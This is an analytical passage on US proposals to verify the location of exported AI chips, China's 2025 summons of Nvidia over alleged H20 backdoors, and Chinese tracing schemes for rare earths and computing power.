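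The draft made other concessions to industry. It extended the deadline from 180 days to a year and let the department limit the rule to products marketed for AI data centres. It listed several acceptable checks, including on-site audits and the timed exchange with a trusted landmark server, and did not require any location hardware in the chip. It also appears to have cut the study of ways to modify smuggled chips. The bill's text had thus become milder two weeks before the Chinese regulator acted. Congress was still considering the bill in March 2026, when a House committee approved a version (CBO, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

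### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full. In a passage on enforcing controls on computing power, the administration described "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" as a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. It recommended that the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council explore "new and existing location verification features" to ensure that chips "are not in countries of concern".

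This is plainly technology denial, since the check would establish whether a chip was in China, and a Chinese company's promises about how it would use the chip could not change the result. The passage is in the plan's section on international diplomacy, where the administration also proposed countering Chinese influence in the bodies that govern AI but did not suggest that location checks might one day support an agreement with Beijing.

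The phrase "new and existing" also mattered in the later dispute because it implied that some advanced chips could already report their location. Bill Foster, the congressman who wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, had told Reuters in May that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the tracking technology. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

### The summons of 31 July

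The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, as Didi Tang of the Associated Press recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the reversal during a visit to Beijing.

On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public on WeChat that manufacturers might have hidden back doors in some foreign chips, devices and software. A manufacturer could then send a signal to switch on a camera or collect data, the ministry said. It suggested that people in important confidential posts use Chinese-made chips and operating systems. The warning was not specifically about Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

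Ten days later the CAC summoned Nvidia and published a short statement. In Geopolitechs' translation, the statement said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, that American legislators had called for "tracking and location" features on exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that "'tracking and location' and 'remote shutdown' technologies for computing chips are already mature". On these grounds, the CAC required Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The English version, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), says only that Nvidia's chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks.

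Some claims in the CAC's statement are much better supported than others. The legislators' demand was real and public, though the bill had not passed and could not have put anything into an H20 that Nvidia had already sold. The experts' claim is harder to assess, because the CAC did not name them and heise online knew of no confirmation that such mature technology existed. The claim may have come from Foster's interview, but the interview supports only the part about tracking, because he said engineers still had to work out the start-up lock. The CAC published no test of the H20 and did not say it had found a back door in the chip.

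Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. The following week it also published a blog post in English and Chinese, described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, that urged American policymakers to drop proposals for hardware features that track or disable chips. 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle that Huang said on 22 August that China had asked about security back doors and that Nvidia had made it very clear the H20 had none. Engineers and officials argued separately over whether a location check counts as a back door.

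### The three laws and the Micron precedent

The CAC based the summons on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. It did not cite particular articles, but Geopolitechs identifies the provisions that fit:

| Law | Whom officials may summon | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 56 | The legal representative or main person responsible at a network operator | They find a significant security risk in a network, or an incident occurs |
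| Data Security Law, Article 44 | Organisations and individuals that process data | They find a significant security risk in the processing |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 64 | The legal representative or main person responsible at a company that processes personal information | They find a significant risk in the processing, or an incident occurs |

Each article lets officials require the recipient to correct the problem, and the third also lets them order an outside audit instead of a summons. The provisions apply more naturally to companies that run networks or hold data than to a company that sells them chips. The CAC presumably used them because a chip might send its users' data abroad or let an outsider into their systems.

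In a summons (约谈), officials question a company and tell it what to supply or correct. Chinese law does not usually treat this as a penalty, and the company's products stay on sale. Even a finding against Nvidia under these rules would have cost it little. Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine for a supplier that refuses to fix security flaws in its products at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). By comparison, Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times.

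A cybersecurity review, which China established in 2020, is a different and much more serious procedure. It examines whether a product or service affects national security. Officials from 13 ministries take part, and the review office needs approval from the Party's cyberspace commission to open a case on its own initiative. If a product fails, operators of critical information infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, can no longer buy it.

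Micron had already gone through this. The CAC opened a review of the company on 31 March 2023, saying it wanted to protect the supply chain of critical infrastructure from hidden product flaws, and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some infrastructure operators had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and many companies the ban didn't cover also became wary of the firm. Micron lost enough revenue that senior American politicians raised the case with the Chinese government.

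The same outcome for the H20 would have shut it out of the government and state-owned market and probably deterred some private buyers. But a public accusation does not always lead to such restrictions. Geopolitechs notes that a cybersecurity association with official backing had called for a review of Intel, another American chipmaker, and that the government had taken no substantial action. By the end of November 2025, the CAC had announced neither a review of Nvidia nor a penalty.

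On the day of the summons, the newsletter Geopolitechs described the CAC's reason for acting as new, because the regulator was treating a plan to require location checks as a security risk before Washington had required them on any chip. The newsletter expected a formal review to remain likely if the United States kept pushing such measures and Nvidia failed to satisfy the CAC.

### Restrictions on buying

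During these months, the Chinese government published no order against buying Nvidia's chips. News organisations, citing only unnamed sources, reported three sets of instructions.

On 12 August, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government work and work related to national security, whether by state enterprises or private companies. Some of the notices may have gone out before the summons.

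Five weeks later the CAC told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. The newspaper first wrote that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word, so the corrected report describes a ban on one product rather than an embargo on the company. The RTX Pro 6000D is a workstation chip that buyers can adapt for AI, and Nvidia had designed it to avoid American restrictions. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The CAC had complained publicly about the H20 in July but published no such complaint about the RTX Pro 6000D.

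On 5 November Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide about more advanced projects case by case.

On 15 September, China's market regulator publicly announced that a preliminary investigation had found Nvidia in breach of the country's anti-monopoly law. The case concerned conditions attached to Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment (Chan 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). The finding put official pressure on Nvidia, though it had nothing to do with tracking or back doors.

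The July statement and the antitrust finding are therefore the firmest evidence of what Beijing did. The purchasing instructions are plausible, since Chinese officials often guide companies privately and several news organisations gave broadly consistent accounts. But nobody published the instructions, so their wording, legal basis and stated reasons remain unknown.

### Security, bargaining or protection

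The CAC cited security as its reason, but some observers suspected that Beijing wanted leverage in trade talks or customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The prospects for checks on computing power depend partly on which motive mattered most. Hardware that both sides had inspected might ease fears of American interference, but it would not increase Huawei's sales.

The argument that China's security concern was real starts with American policy. Members of Congress wanted tracking, one of them wanted chips that would not start without a licence, and the White House wanted to use location features against countries of concern. Even without finding a back door, a Chinese regulator could worry about a supplier whose government was discussing such measures. The reported H20 guidance also fits this argument, because it was strictest where spying or a sudden shutdown would do the most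 harm. The United States had used similar reasoning when it acted against Huawei over fears of back doors.

The evidence is weaker on the H20 itself. Nvidia had developed the chip in late 2023, but the CAC raised its concerns publicly only after Washington had banned the chip's export and then allowed it again. The CAC published nothing that an independent engineer could check. It may have had classified information, but the published record shows a suspicion about what American officials might do and no demonstrated fault in the chip.

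The timing gave some support to the view that the summons was a bargaining move. American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July, and the CAC summoned Nvidia two days later. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, reads the summons as a warning and notes how soon it came after the talks. Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) reports that the antitrust finding came during another round of talks in Madrid. A summons is also useful in negotiations because the regulator can drop the matter without reversing a ruling. Washington gained a direct financial interest in Nvidia's sales in China in August, when the Trump administration arranged to take 15% of the revenue from some of them.

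But the two governments were negotiating for much of the summer, so many regulatory steps would have fallen close to a meeting. Private guidance to buyers is also a poor threat unless someone leaks it. The November report is even harder to explain as bargaining, because it came less than a week after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in South Korea. Officials may have given the instructions earlier, however. MOFCOM had denied that Washington lifted the H20 ban at China's request. Chinese negotiators would have had good reason to deny this if they did not want to owe a concession for the chip.

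American officials supplied some of the evidence for protection. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could curb Huawei's growth in China. Scepticism about the chip then rose sharply in China. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, claimed that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20. He thought Chinese companies still bought the H20 only for its higher bandwidth and for CUDA, the Nvidia software on which many AI developers depend, and that keeping them away from the chip would push them to adapt to Chinese hardware.

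Denying Nvidia's chips to large Chinese companies would slow some of their AI work, and their planned orders show that they still wanted the chips. Beijing could not ignore this, which may explain why the reported measures began with sensitive uses and one workstation chip, and why the November rule applied only to state-funded projects.

No official document establishes whether Beijing acted for security or to protect Chinese chipmakers, and both motives could easily have played a part. Security concerns best explain the text of the summons and the early focus on government work. Protectionism better explains a rule that admits only Chinese chips, because Nvidia could not satisfy it even by proving that its products had no tracking or shutdown functions. CSIS argues that Beijing would present even limited American tracking requirements as overreach and use them to promote domestic alternatives.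 If CSIS is right, the Chip Security Act helped Chinese chipmakers before Congress had voted on it, because it gave officials who already favoured them a security argument they could support with American sources.

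## Are location checks back doors? The argument since 2025

When the CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, it did not claim to have found a back door in the H20 chip, but state media and commentators went further over the next two weeks. In computer security, a back door is a hidden way for an outsider to reach or control a device. Chinese writers used the term in that sense, but they also applied it to tracking features that American legislators were debating openly, and to the risk that such a feature would later become an off switch.

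They therefore made three claims: that Nvidia's chips already contained tracking or shutdown functions, that American law would require them, and that a function for locating chips could become one for controlling them. There is little evidence of hidden functions, and some commentators exaggerated what the law would require. The fear that location checks would lead to control is much better supported, mostly by American sources.

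### What Chinese state media published

Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security warned about back doors in foreign chips. According to Geopolitechs, the ministry also advised readers to update their systems regularly, check device logs and monitor abnormal network traffic. These ordinary precautions would help an operator notice a chip that was sending data to an outsider, but not a shutdown function that stayed inactive until a particular date or signal.

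InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide ‘security proofs’ to regain trust* reports that an article published on 1 August, headed "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", called on the company to produce "convincing security proofs". *‘How can we trust you?’* (Jiang, 2025) describes the article as a People's Daily opinion piece. Other news organisations also treated it as a message from the Communist Party's main newspaper.

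People's Daily never printed the article. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, found that Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the paper's commentary page, had posted it on the paper's WeChat commentary account, with a video version. Meng signed off as the readers' "Party newspaper commentary guy", not as "People's Daily commentator", the title the paper reserves for articles that express the leadership's agreed view. Bandurski calls the post an "attack-dog tactic" and compares it to the way the Party uses Global Times. The post was still official in a sense, since the paper published it on its own account, but the leadership had not put its authority behind the accusation and could easily drop it.

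The English-language state press was also careful. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), a China Daily article, cited experts who said the risks would badly damage Nvidia's global business "if validated".

Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, made the most detailed technical case on the weekend of 9 and 10 August. According to an English version on Futu, a brokerage's news site, it argued that a back door in the H20 would be "highly targeted" because Nvidia sold the chip almost exclusively to China, so using the back door would cause no "collateral damage" elsewhere. This is a fair point. The common argument that Washington would never weaken chips that American hospitals and armed forces rely on doesn't apply to a chip made for one country.

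The account then described how someone could build the back door. In *H20 Hate From Official China*, Schneider and Zhang summarise the hardware options as a modified bootloader, the program that starts a chip's other software, and a shutdown triggered by physical conditions. An expert from the Chinese security company Qianxin told Yuyuan Tantian that a manufacturer could add a hardware shutdown function fairly easily during production, though at high cost. Software, or software combined with hardware, would be more flexible. The account mainly suspected CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because its updates could carry hidden vulnerabilities.

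The software argument weakens the targeting argument. More than 4 million developers worldwide use CUDA, so a vulnerability in it would affect many people outside China unless its designers limited it to the H20. The larger problem is that Yuyuan Tantian described ways to build a back door but gave no evidence that anyone had built one.

The account also criticised the H20 for reasons unrelated to security. It said the chip was inadequate for training models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in an AI system) and put its energy efficiency at 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for advanced chips. The article concluded that buyers could refuse a chip that was "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. An inspection that found no back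 door would have addressed only the complaint about safety.

Schneider and Zhang infer from the sequence of warning, summons and article that someone above any single ministry had agreed to the campaign. They think the security services, industrial officials and diplomats each had their own reasons to support it. The inference is plausible but rests on timing and on what each ministry stood to gain. It also fits Bandurski's reading of the post, since leaders can approve a campaign and still leave the harshest language to a WeChat account.

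### The American sources behind the accusation

The CAC attributed its central technical claim, that tracking and remote shutdown were "already mature", to unnamed American AI experts. The claim about tracking was broadly accurate. Reuters had reported in May that the technology for verifying chips' locations existed but was not widely used, and that Google already tracked its own AI chips across its data centres. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips "already exists", in a passage reproduced on SemiWiki.

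By contrast, American researchers had only described designs for remote shutdown, mainly offline licensing, and the technology was not mature. CNAS had also said that it did not advocate shutdown at will. The CAC's statement overstated how advanced the research was and left out the researchers' reservations.

It is harder to tell how far state media relied on the research literature. Schneider and Zhang's summary of the Yuyuan Tantian article mentions no American think-tank report. The article's concern about the bootloader recalls the security module that CNAS proposed in January 2024, but the bootloader is an obvious place to look for a back door. CNAS also proposed a feature that buyers would know about, whereas Yuyuan Tantian described a secret one.

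In an article opposing the Chip Security Act, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group that also opposes back doors in encryption, cited the January 2024 RAND and CNAS reports as evidence that policymakers might require kill switches. It said such designs "could effectively create a backdoor" for malicious actors to exploit. A Chinese commentator could have taken much of the case against on-chip governance from this article.

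### Functions already in the chips

The columnist Wang Xinxi went further than the CAC. In an article quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that Nvidia "may have already added" location tracking to its chips even though Congress had not passed the bill. His evidence was that all of Nvidia's computing chips have private areas that hold encrypted data, which makes a back door technically possible. Asia Times also reports a claim attributed to Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, that someone could plant malicious code while a chip was being made, packaged or tested. Chinese buyers would struggle to detect it because so many suppliers and distributors handle the chips.

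Both arguments show that a back door could exist. They apply equally to almost any advanced chip from any country, including chips with encrypted areas that protect the user's data. Zhou's point about the supply chain is a good reason to test chips, but neither he nor Wang is reported to have tested an H20.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that the company's chips had no back doors or kill switches and that company policy would not allow them, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning, as CNAS had done. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T exposed a serious flaw in that chip's government back door, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

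The chips do contain most of what a location check needs. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain the necessary encryption key. New firmware could use the key, and researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. The H20 is a cut-down version of that chip, so it may well have the same key. Cloud companies also use the key for an ordinary purpose, attestation.

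Some IT experts cited by Asia Times said Nvidia could also locate chips through its existing management software, because every chip has a unique serial number. But data centre operators run this software to manage their own machines. It would help Nvidia find a smuggled chip only if the data reached the company, and a smuggler could prevent that.

Nvidia's public statements made its position harder to trust. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said it was impossible to find AI chips after they were sold, according to Asia Times. In December the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors chips across data centres. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the proposed tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had privately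 said to him about chip tracking, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Even if he is right that location checks could be added, Reber's statement that the chips had no back doors could still be true. The evidence supports the claim that Nvidia's chips have the components for location checks, but it does not show that the H20 secretly reported its position. There is no public evidence of a working shutdown function.

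A commentator who wanted "convincing security proofs" could still say that Nvidia had not provided any. Publishing its firmware or letting Chinese laboratories take chips apart would not completely rule out a well-hidden function. How much inspection would be enough is a political decision, and Beijing did not say publicly what it would accept.

### The trackers hidden in shipments

On 13 August, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips to find out whether the chips were being diverted to China. Anonymous sources told Reuters that law enforcement hoped to use the data to "build cases against people and companies" that profited from breaking export controls. Discussing the report, Schneider and Zhang wrote that China's security services had been "onto something".

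This report is the best evidence that the United States was secretly tracking chips. It relied on anonymous officials, but American agencies have a clear motive for such tracking. It also exposed a limit of Nvidia's denial, which covered the company's products but could not cover what officials might add to a crate on its way to a buyer.

But the trackers are very different from the back doors that Yuyuan Tantian described. They are separate devices that a buyer can find and remove, and they show where a shipment went rather than giving access to a working chip or the data on it. Police in many countries hide trackers in suspicious cargo, and the reported targets were shipments that might break American law. The episode therefore gives China more reason to suspect the US government than to suspect the H20, which Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

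The Chinese government took little visible action over the trackers. The CAC had publicly challenged Nvidia over functions it had not shown to exist, yet it announced no new measure against the company after a report of actual tracking. Schneider and Zhang, writing within days of the report, cite no Chinese official on the subject. There was perhaps little a regulator could do, since Nvidia may not have known about the devices and a Chinese complaint would have amounted to defending the smuggling of chips that American law barred from China.

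### What the law would require

The CAC said only that American legislators had "called for" tracking on exported chips, which was true, but later commentary was less careful. After a House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 said that chips covered by the bill would need built-in, real-time location checks and could be disabled remotely if moved to unauthorised places.

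Neither statement accurately describes the bill as it stood in 2026. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede* (2026) reports that a company could meet the requirement through data-centre inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip. Chips would therefore not need built-in tracking, although MIT Technology Review considers signals the hardest option to evade. Infobae adds that the bill would let the authorities locate diverted chips but not switch them off.

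Supporters of the bill also overstate its protections. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. It cites the kill-switch clause in the draft amendment of July 2025. That clause limits only what the Act requires, and it does not mention back doors or spyware. The group also says location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. But the original text of May 2025 let the Commerce Department keep a register of exported chips and their users.

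HK01's mistake about remote disabling is understandable, because the original Senate bill ordered a study of ways to modify chips that had reached buyers illegally. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law treated that study as a step towards a kill switch, but it exaggerated when it wrote that manufacturers would "in effect" install one. The bill ordered officials only to examine whether such methods were feasible, and the House amendment appears to have dropped even that requirement.

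The bill would require companies to verify where exported chips are, but not to build tracking into them, so the claim that American law would require tracking is partly right. The claim that it would require remote shutdown is wrong. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the package.

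### From locating a chip to disabling it

Supporters of response-time checks have a good technical answer to the charge that tracking amounts to control. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the software would run separately from the chip's computing work, much as temperature monitoring does. It would estimate the chip's position to within about 50 miles, but it would have no access to the data or models on the chip and could not slow the chip down or switch it off. A chip moved to China would therefore keep working. The software would use the same secure channels as Nvidia's existing attestation service, and the chip's owner would control it. The group quotes Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

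Owner control makes the check acceptable to a buyer, but it also makes enforcement harder. A smuggler who controls the software can turn it off. The missing replies might alert the authorities that something had happened to the chip, but they could do little about it from Washington. Anyone who wants the check to stop smuggling will be tempted to add a penalty for missing replies, such as making the chip stop working, which would take control away from the owner.

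Foster's proposals have followed this logic. In May 2025 he planned to have regulators stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. He feared that the Chinese military would use large numbers of chips to design weapons or develop artificial general intelligence, which he considered as immediate a danger as nuclear technology. *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China*, published on the American-oriented hardware site Wccftech, was already calling his idea a "kill switch" more than two months before the CAC summoned Nvidia, so Chinese critics did not invent the label.

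The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored, did not include the start-up lock. In November 2026 he said that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year. Advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, Infobae reports. According to Ynet, the plan responds to the weakness of location checks, which reveal smuggling only after it has happened and do not allow anyone to disable the chip. Foster also said that support among his colleagues had grown because of a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected chip smuggling.

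The strongest evidence on the Chinese side is that a leading sponsor of the location bill considers it inadequate because it lacks a shutdown function, and he intends to propose one. Beijing can make its argument by quoting him, without classified intelligence or a hidden circuit.

Foster's plan is limited evidence. He is one legislator, his stricter bill had no published text in November 2026, and the Act's sponsors had moved the other way in 2025 by adding a clause about kill switches. He also had not announced important details, such as whether a chip would check its licence once or repeatedly and whether chips inside the United States would need licences too. A single check when a chip first starts would give Washington far less control than a monthly one.

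There is a different, engineering reason for concern. A response-time check adds little to what Nvidia could already do to a chip, because the company writes the firmware and the software that most customers use. It could add a licence check through an update, so Yuyuan Tantian was right that updates are a possible route, whether or not a chip reports its location. A legal requirement would change Washington's role by establishing that the government could tell Nvidia which security functions to ship. Data centres can refuse updates, but they may then go without security fixes and support for new programs.

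Security specialists add that such functions can fail even if the government has no bad intent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that hackers could learn the locations of chips in sensitive military or government systems, or use the mechanism to disrupt the chips themselves. If the chips supported health care or critical infrastructure, people could die. Older chips would keep any flaws in the mechanism long after manufacturers had moved on to newer ones.

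The CAIS Action Fund replies that Nvidia's chips already have attestation and that location checks need only a software update. That is a reasonable answer for a check that measures distance, though any software that responds to outside messages adds some risk. It is a poor answer for licensing, because someone who gained control of a licensing system could stop large numbers of chips at once, whereas someone who stole the signing key for a location check could fake chips' positions.

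The claim that tracking could become control is therefore a sound prediction about American politics, but it does not accurately describe how location checks work. In an agreement between rivals, both sides could guard against this risk by inspecting the checking software and approving every change to it, so that neither could add a shutdown function alone. The American bill gives the buyer's government no say over the software.

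### The precedent of Huawei

ThePrint's *China doesn’t trust Nvidia chips* reports that Chinese analysts accused Washington of hypocrisy, saying it had undermined Huawei on national security grounds while exporting hardware capable of surveillance. The United States restricted Huawei's network equipment in 2019 over fears of back doors. American officials did not publish evidence of a back door that outside engineers could verify, and argued mainly that Chinese law could compel the company to help the intelligence services.

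The CAC's case against the H20 likewise rested on suspicion of the supplier's government rather than on a demonstrated fault. It was stronger in one respect, because members of Congress had openly proposed the functions that Beijing feared. The American precedent also shows how hard it is for a company to escape such an accusation. Huawei's denials did not persuade Washington, and Nvidia's could not rule out new requirements from Congress.

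## China's own tracking rules and its answer to the H200 offer, October 2025 to April 2026

While Chinese commentators attacked American chips that might report their location, Chinese ministries were building their own tracking systems. Rare earth producers had to report their customers, and the industry ministry was assigning codes to the country's computing resources. In October 2025, MOFCOM claimed the right to track Chinese rare earths into foreign factories. That winter, Washington added customer checks and reporting requirements to US chip sales.

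### Tracing rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China dominates their production. The State Council, China's cabinet, ordered a tracing system for the industry in its *Regulations on the Administration of Rare Earths* (2024). Companies that mine, separate, smelt, recycle or export rare earths must record where their products go and enter the records in a system that the industry ministry runs with the commerce, customs, tax and natural resources authorities. Officials can fine a company 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $28,000) for failing to keep or enter these records truthfully. If the company still refuses to comply, they can halt its production and raise the fine to as much as 1 million yuan.

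The ministry's draft tracing measures (2025) describe the system in more detail. Companies would have until the 10th of each month to enter each product's batch number, quantity and specification, their suppliers and buyers, and their stock. The ministry also encouraged companies to put a coded label on every unit they sold. The tax and customs authorities would connect their own data, so officials could compare a declared sale with its invoice and export licence. A company trying to hide a buyer would have to falsify several records.

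The system seems to have started operating around 1 June 2025. Sources told Jackson and Jin, in *China increases scrutiny over rare earth magnets with new tracking system*, that magnet producers now had to submit trading volumes and client names online. Another source said Beijing wanted eventually to track the whole production chain and crack down on smuggling, illegal mining and tax evasion. *Rare Earth Product Traceability System Mandated from June 1 for Enhanced Industry* (2025), from the metals-market information service SMM, gives the same starting date and lists companies from mining to foreign trade among those covered.

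The legal details are less certain. CISTEC (2025), a Japanese export-control organisation, noted in late August that the ministry had consulted on tracing and production quotas together but had issued only the quota rules. The draft's definition of rare-earth products does not mention magnets, so the evidence that magnet makers must report comes from news organisations and their sources. The quota rules require producers to keep records of product flows, which feed into the ministry's system, according to Trivium China's *Beijing builds out REE traceability system* (2025).

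This method is closer to the customer records that American officials want from cloud providers than to a location check, which relies on a chip responding to a server, something a magnet can't do. Beijing requires sellers to report where the goods went. If they don't, its inspectors can enter their premises and seize goods.

### Rules for foreign factories

On 9 October 2025, MOFCOM's Announcement 61 (2025) extended China's rare-earth export controls to companies outside China. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to send certain magnets and other rare-earth goods from one foreign country to another if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value, so $1 of Chinese dysprosium in a $1,000 component would be enough. The rules also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology and listed goods that came from China.

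MOFCOM would normally refuse licences for foreign military users, companies on its control lists and any use that might increase military potential. It would decide case by case on materials for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for developing AI with potential military uses. The chip threshold is close to the one in the American rules of October 2022. For AI, Chinese officials would judge the purpose of foreign projects before releasing materials to them, much as BIS judges Chinese projects before releasing chips.

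Sellers would pass the rules on to buyers in a "compliance notice" (合规告知书). In MOFCOM's model text, the seller states the share of controlled Chinese materials in the goods, warns the recipient that re-export may need a licence, and asks them to give a similar notice to the next buyer. No central register would record these notices. MOFCOM would learn about a shipment when somebody applied for a licence or when an exporter in China declared the final destination at customs. Sellers of goods for emergencies such as disaster relief would not need a licence, but they would have to report the export by email within 10 working days and promise that the goods would not be used to harm China. A dishonest company could stop passing on the notice, and Chinese inspectors would need a foreign government's consent to visit its factory.

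MOFCOM never applied the 0.1% threshold. It was due to take effect on 1 December, but on 7 November, after the truce between Trump and Xi, MOFCOM suspended the October rules for a year in Announcement 70 (2025). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports a further pause until 10 January 2027. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists the rules on foreign re-exporters among those suspended. According to S&P Global, the licensing of exports from China itself, introduced in April 2025, was still in place in June 2026.

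Beijing therefore kept its control over goods leaving China and temporarily set aside its claim to control what foreigners did with them. The October rules are good evidence that Chinese officials don't object in principle to asking foreign buyers about end use, but they show little about how Beijing would run such a system, because it suspended them within a month.

### Codes for computing power

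The industry ministry issued its *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* (2025) in May 2025. Many Chinese data centres had spare capacity that customers could not easily find or use. In its explanation of the plan (2025), the ministry says it wants computing power to be as convenient to use as water and electricity. To catalogue computing resources, it is creating a standard identifier (算力标识) that encodes each resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. The ministry aims to connect leading companies' public computing resources by 2026 and most of the country's public computing resources by 2028.

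Shanghai's government published a construction plan for the network's nodes. Under the plan, a provider registers with a regional or industry node, receives a unique identifier and files it with the national node. Gateways collect live information about the provider's resources, the platforms that sell them and the applications that use them. The regional system sends the monitoring information to the national node. Companies build the parts that trade and schedule computing power, while local communications regulators build the identifier and monitoring systems. A 2026 Shanghai notice invited companies in important industries to apply to build nodes under this scheme.

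Researchers at the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have proposed going further. *Design of a computing resource identifier system for internet of computing* (Liu Ruming and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifiers with identity authentication, repeated checks and "real-time positioning and addressing". In networking, "positioning" can mean finding a resource on the network, so the phrase doesn't prove that the researchers intend a geographic check.

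The scheme would leave large gaps if used to verify AI limits. It covers "public" computing power, which apparently means capacity that providers offer to others, so it may exclude a company's private training cluster. The identifier describes a pool of resources rather than an individual chip, and providers register their own resources. The ministry presented the scheme as a way to match supply with demand and did not mention limiting what AI developers may train.

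Even so, the scheme is the closest Chinese counterpart to the registers that an agreement would need. Chinese regulators would continuously see where some computing power is, who owns it and how busy it is. If the United States had a similar register, the two governments could exchange totals without querying each other's chips, though the Chinese scheme doesn't provide for such an exchange.

Chinese ministries receive the data in all of these systems. In April 2026, the State Council issued Decree 834, on supply-chain security. It also supports more tracking by Beijing and discourages some tracking by others. The decree directs officials to share information and continuously monitor supply chains in important sectors, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). Article 13 allows them to act against anyone who breaks Chinese law when collecting supply-chain information inside China.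 The original Chip Security Act was similarly one-sided, since only the US government would have had access to its register of exported chips.

### Nvidia's software and the H200 decision

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was operating in. According to TRT World, the software uses the response-time method and relies on security functions in the chip and servers run by Nvidia. Customers would choose whether to install it. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that, according to an Nvidia official, the company originally wrote the software to let customers track the performance of large numbers of chips. The official also said its location estimates were about as accurate as those of other internet-based services.

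Nvidia planned to release the software first for its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation functions than earlier generations, and was still studying whether older chips could use it. The company also stressed that the software could not disable a chip. The software stayed optional until the US government turned to compulsory location checks in late 2026.

On 8 December, the same week as the Reuters report, Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25% payment to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell, so the new software, as Reuters first described it, did not yet support the chip that Washington was offering to China.

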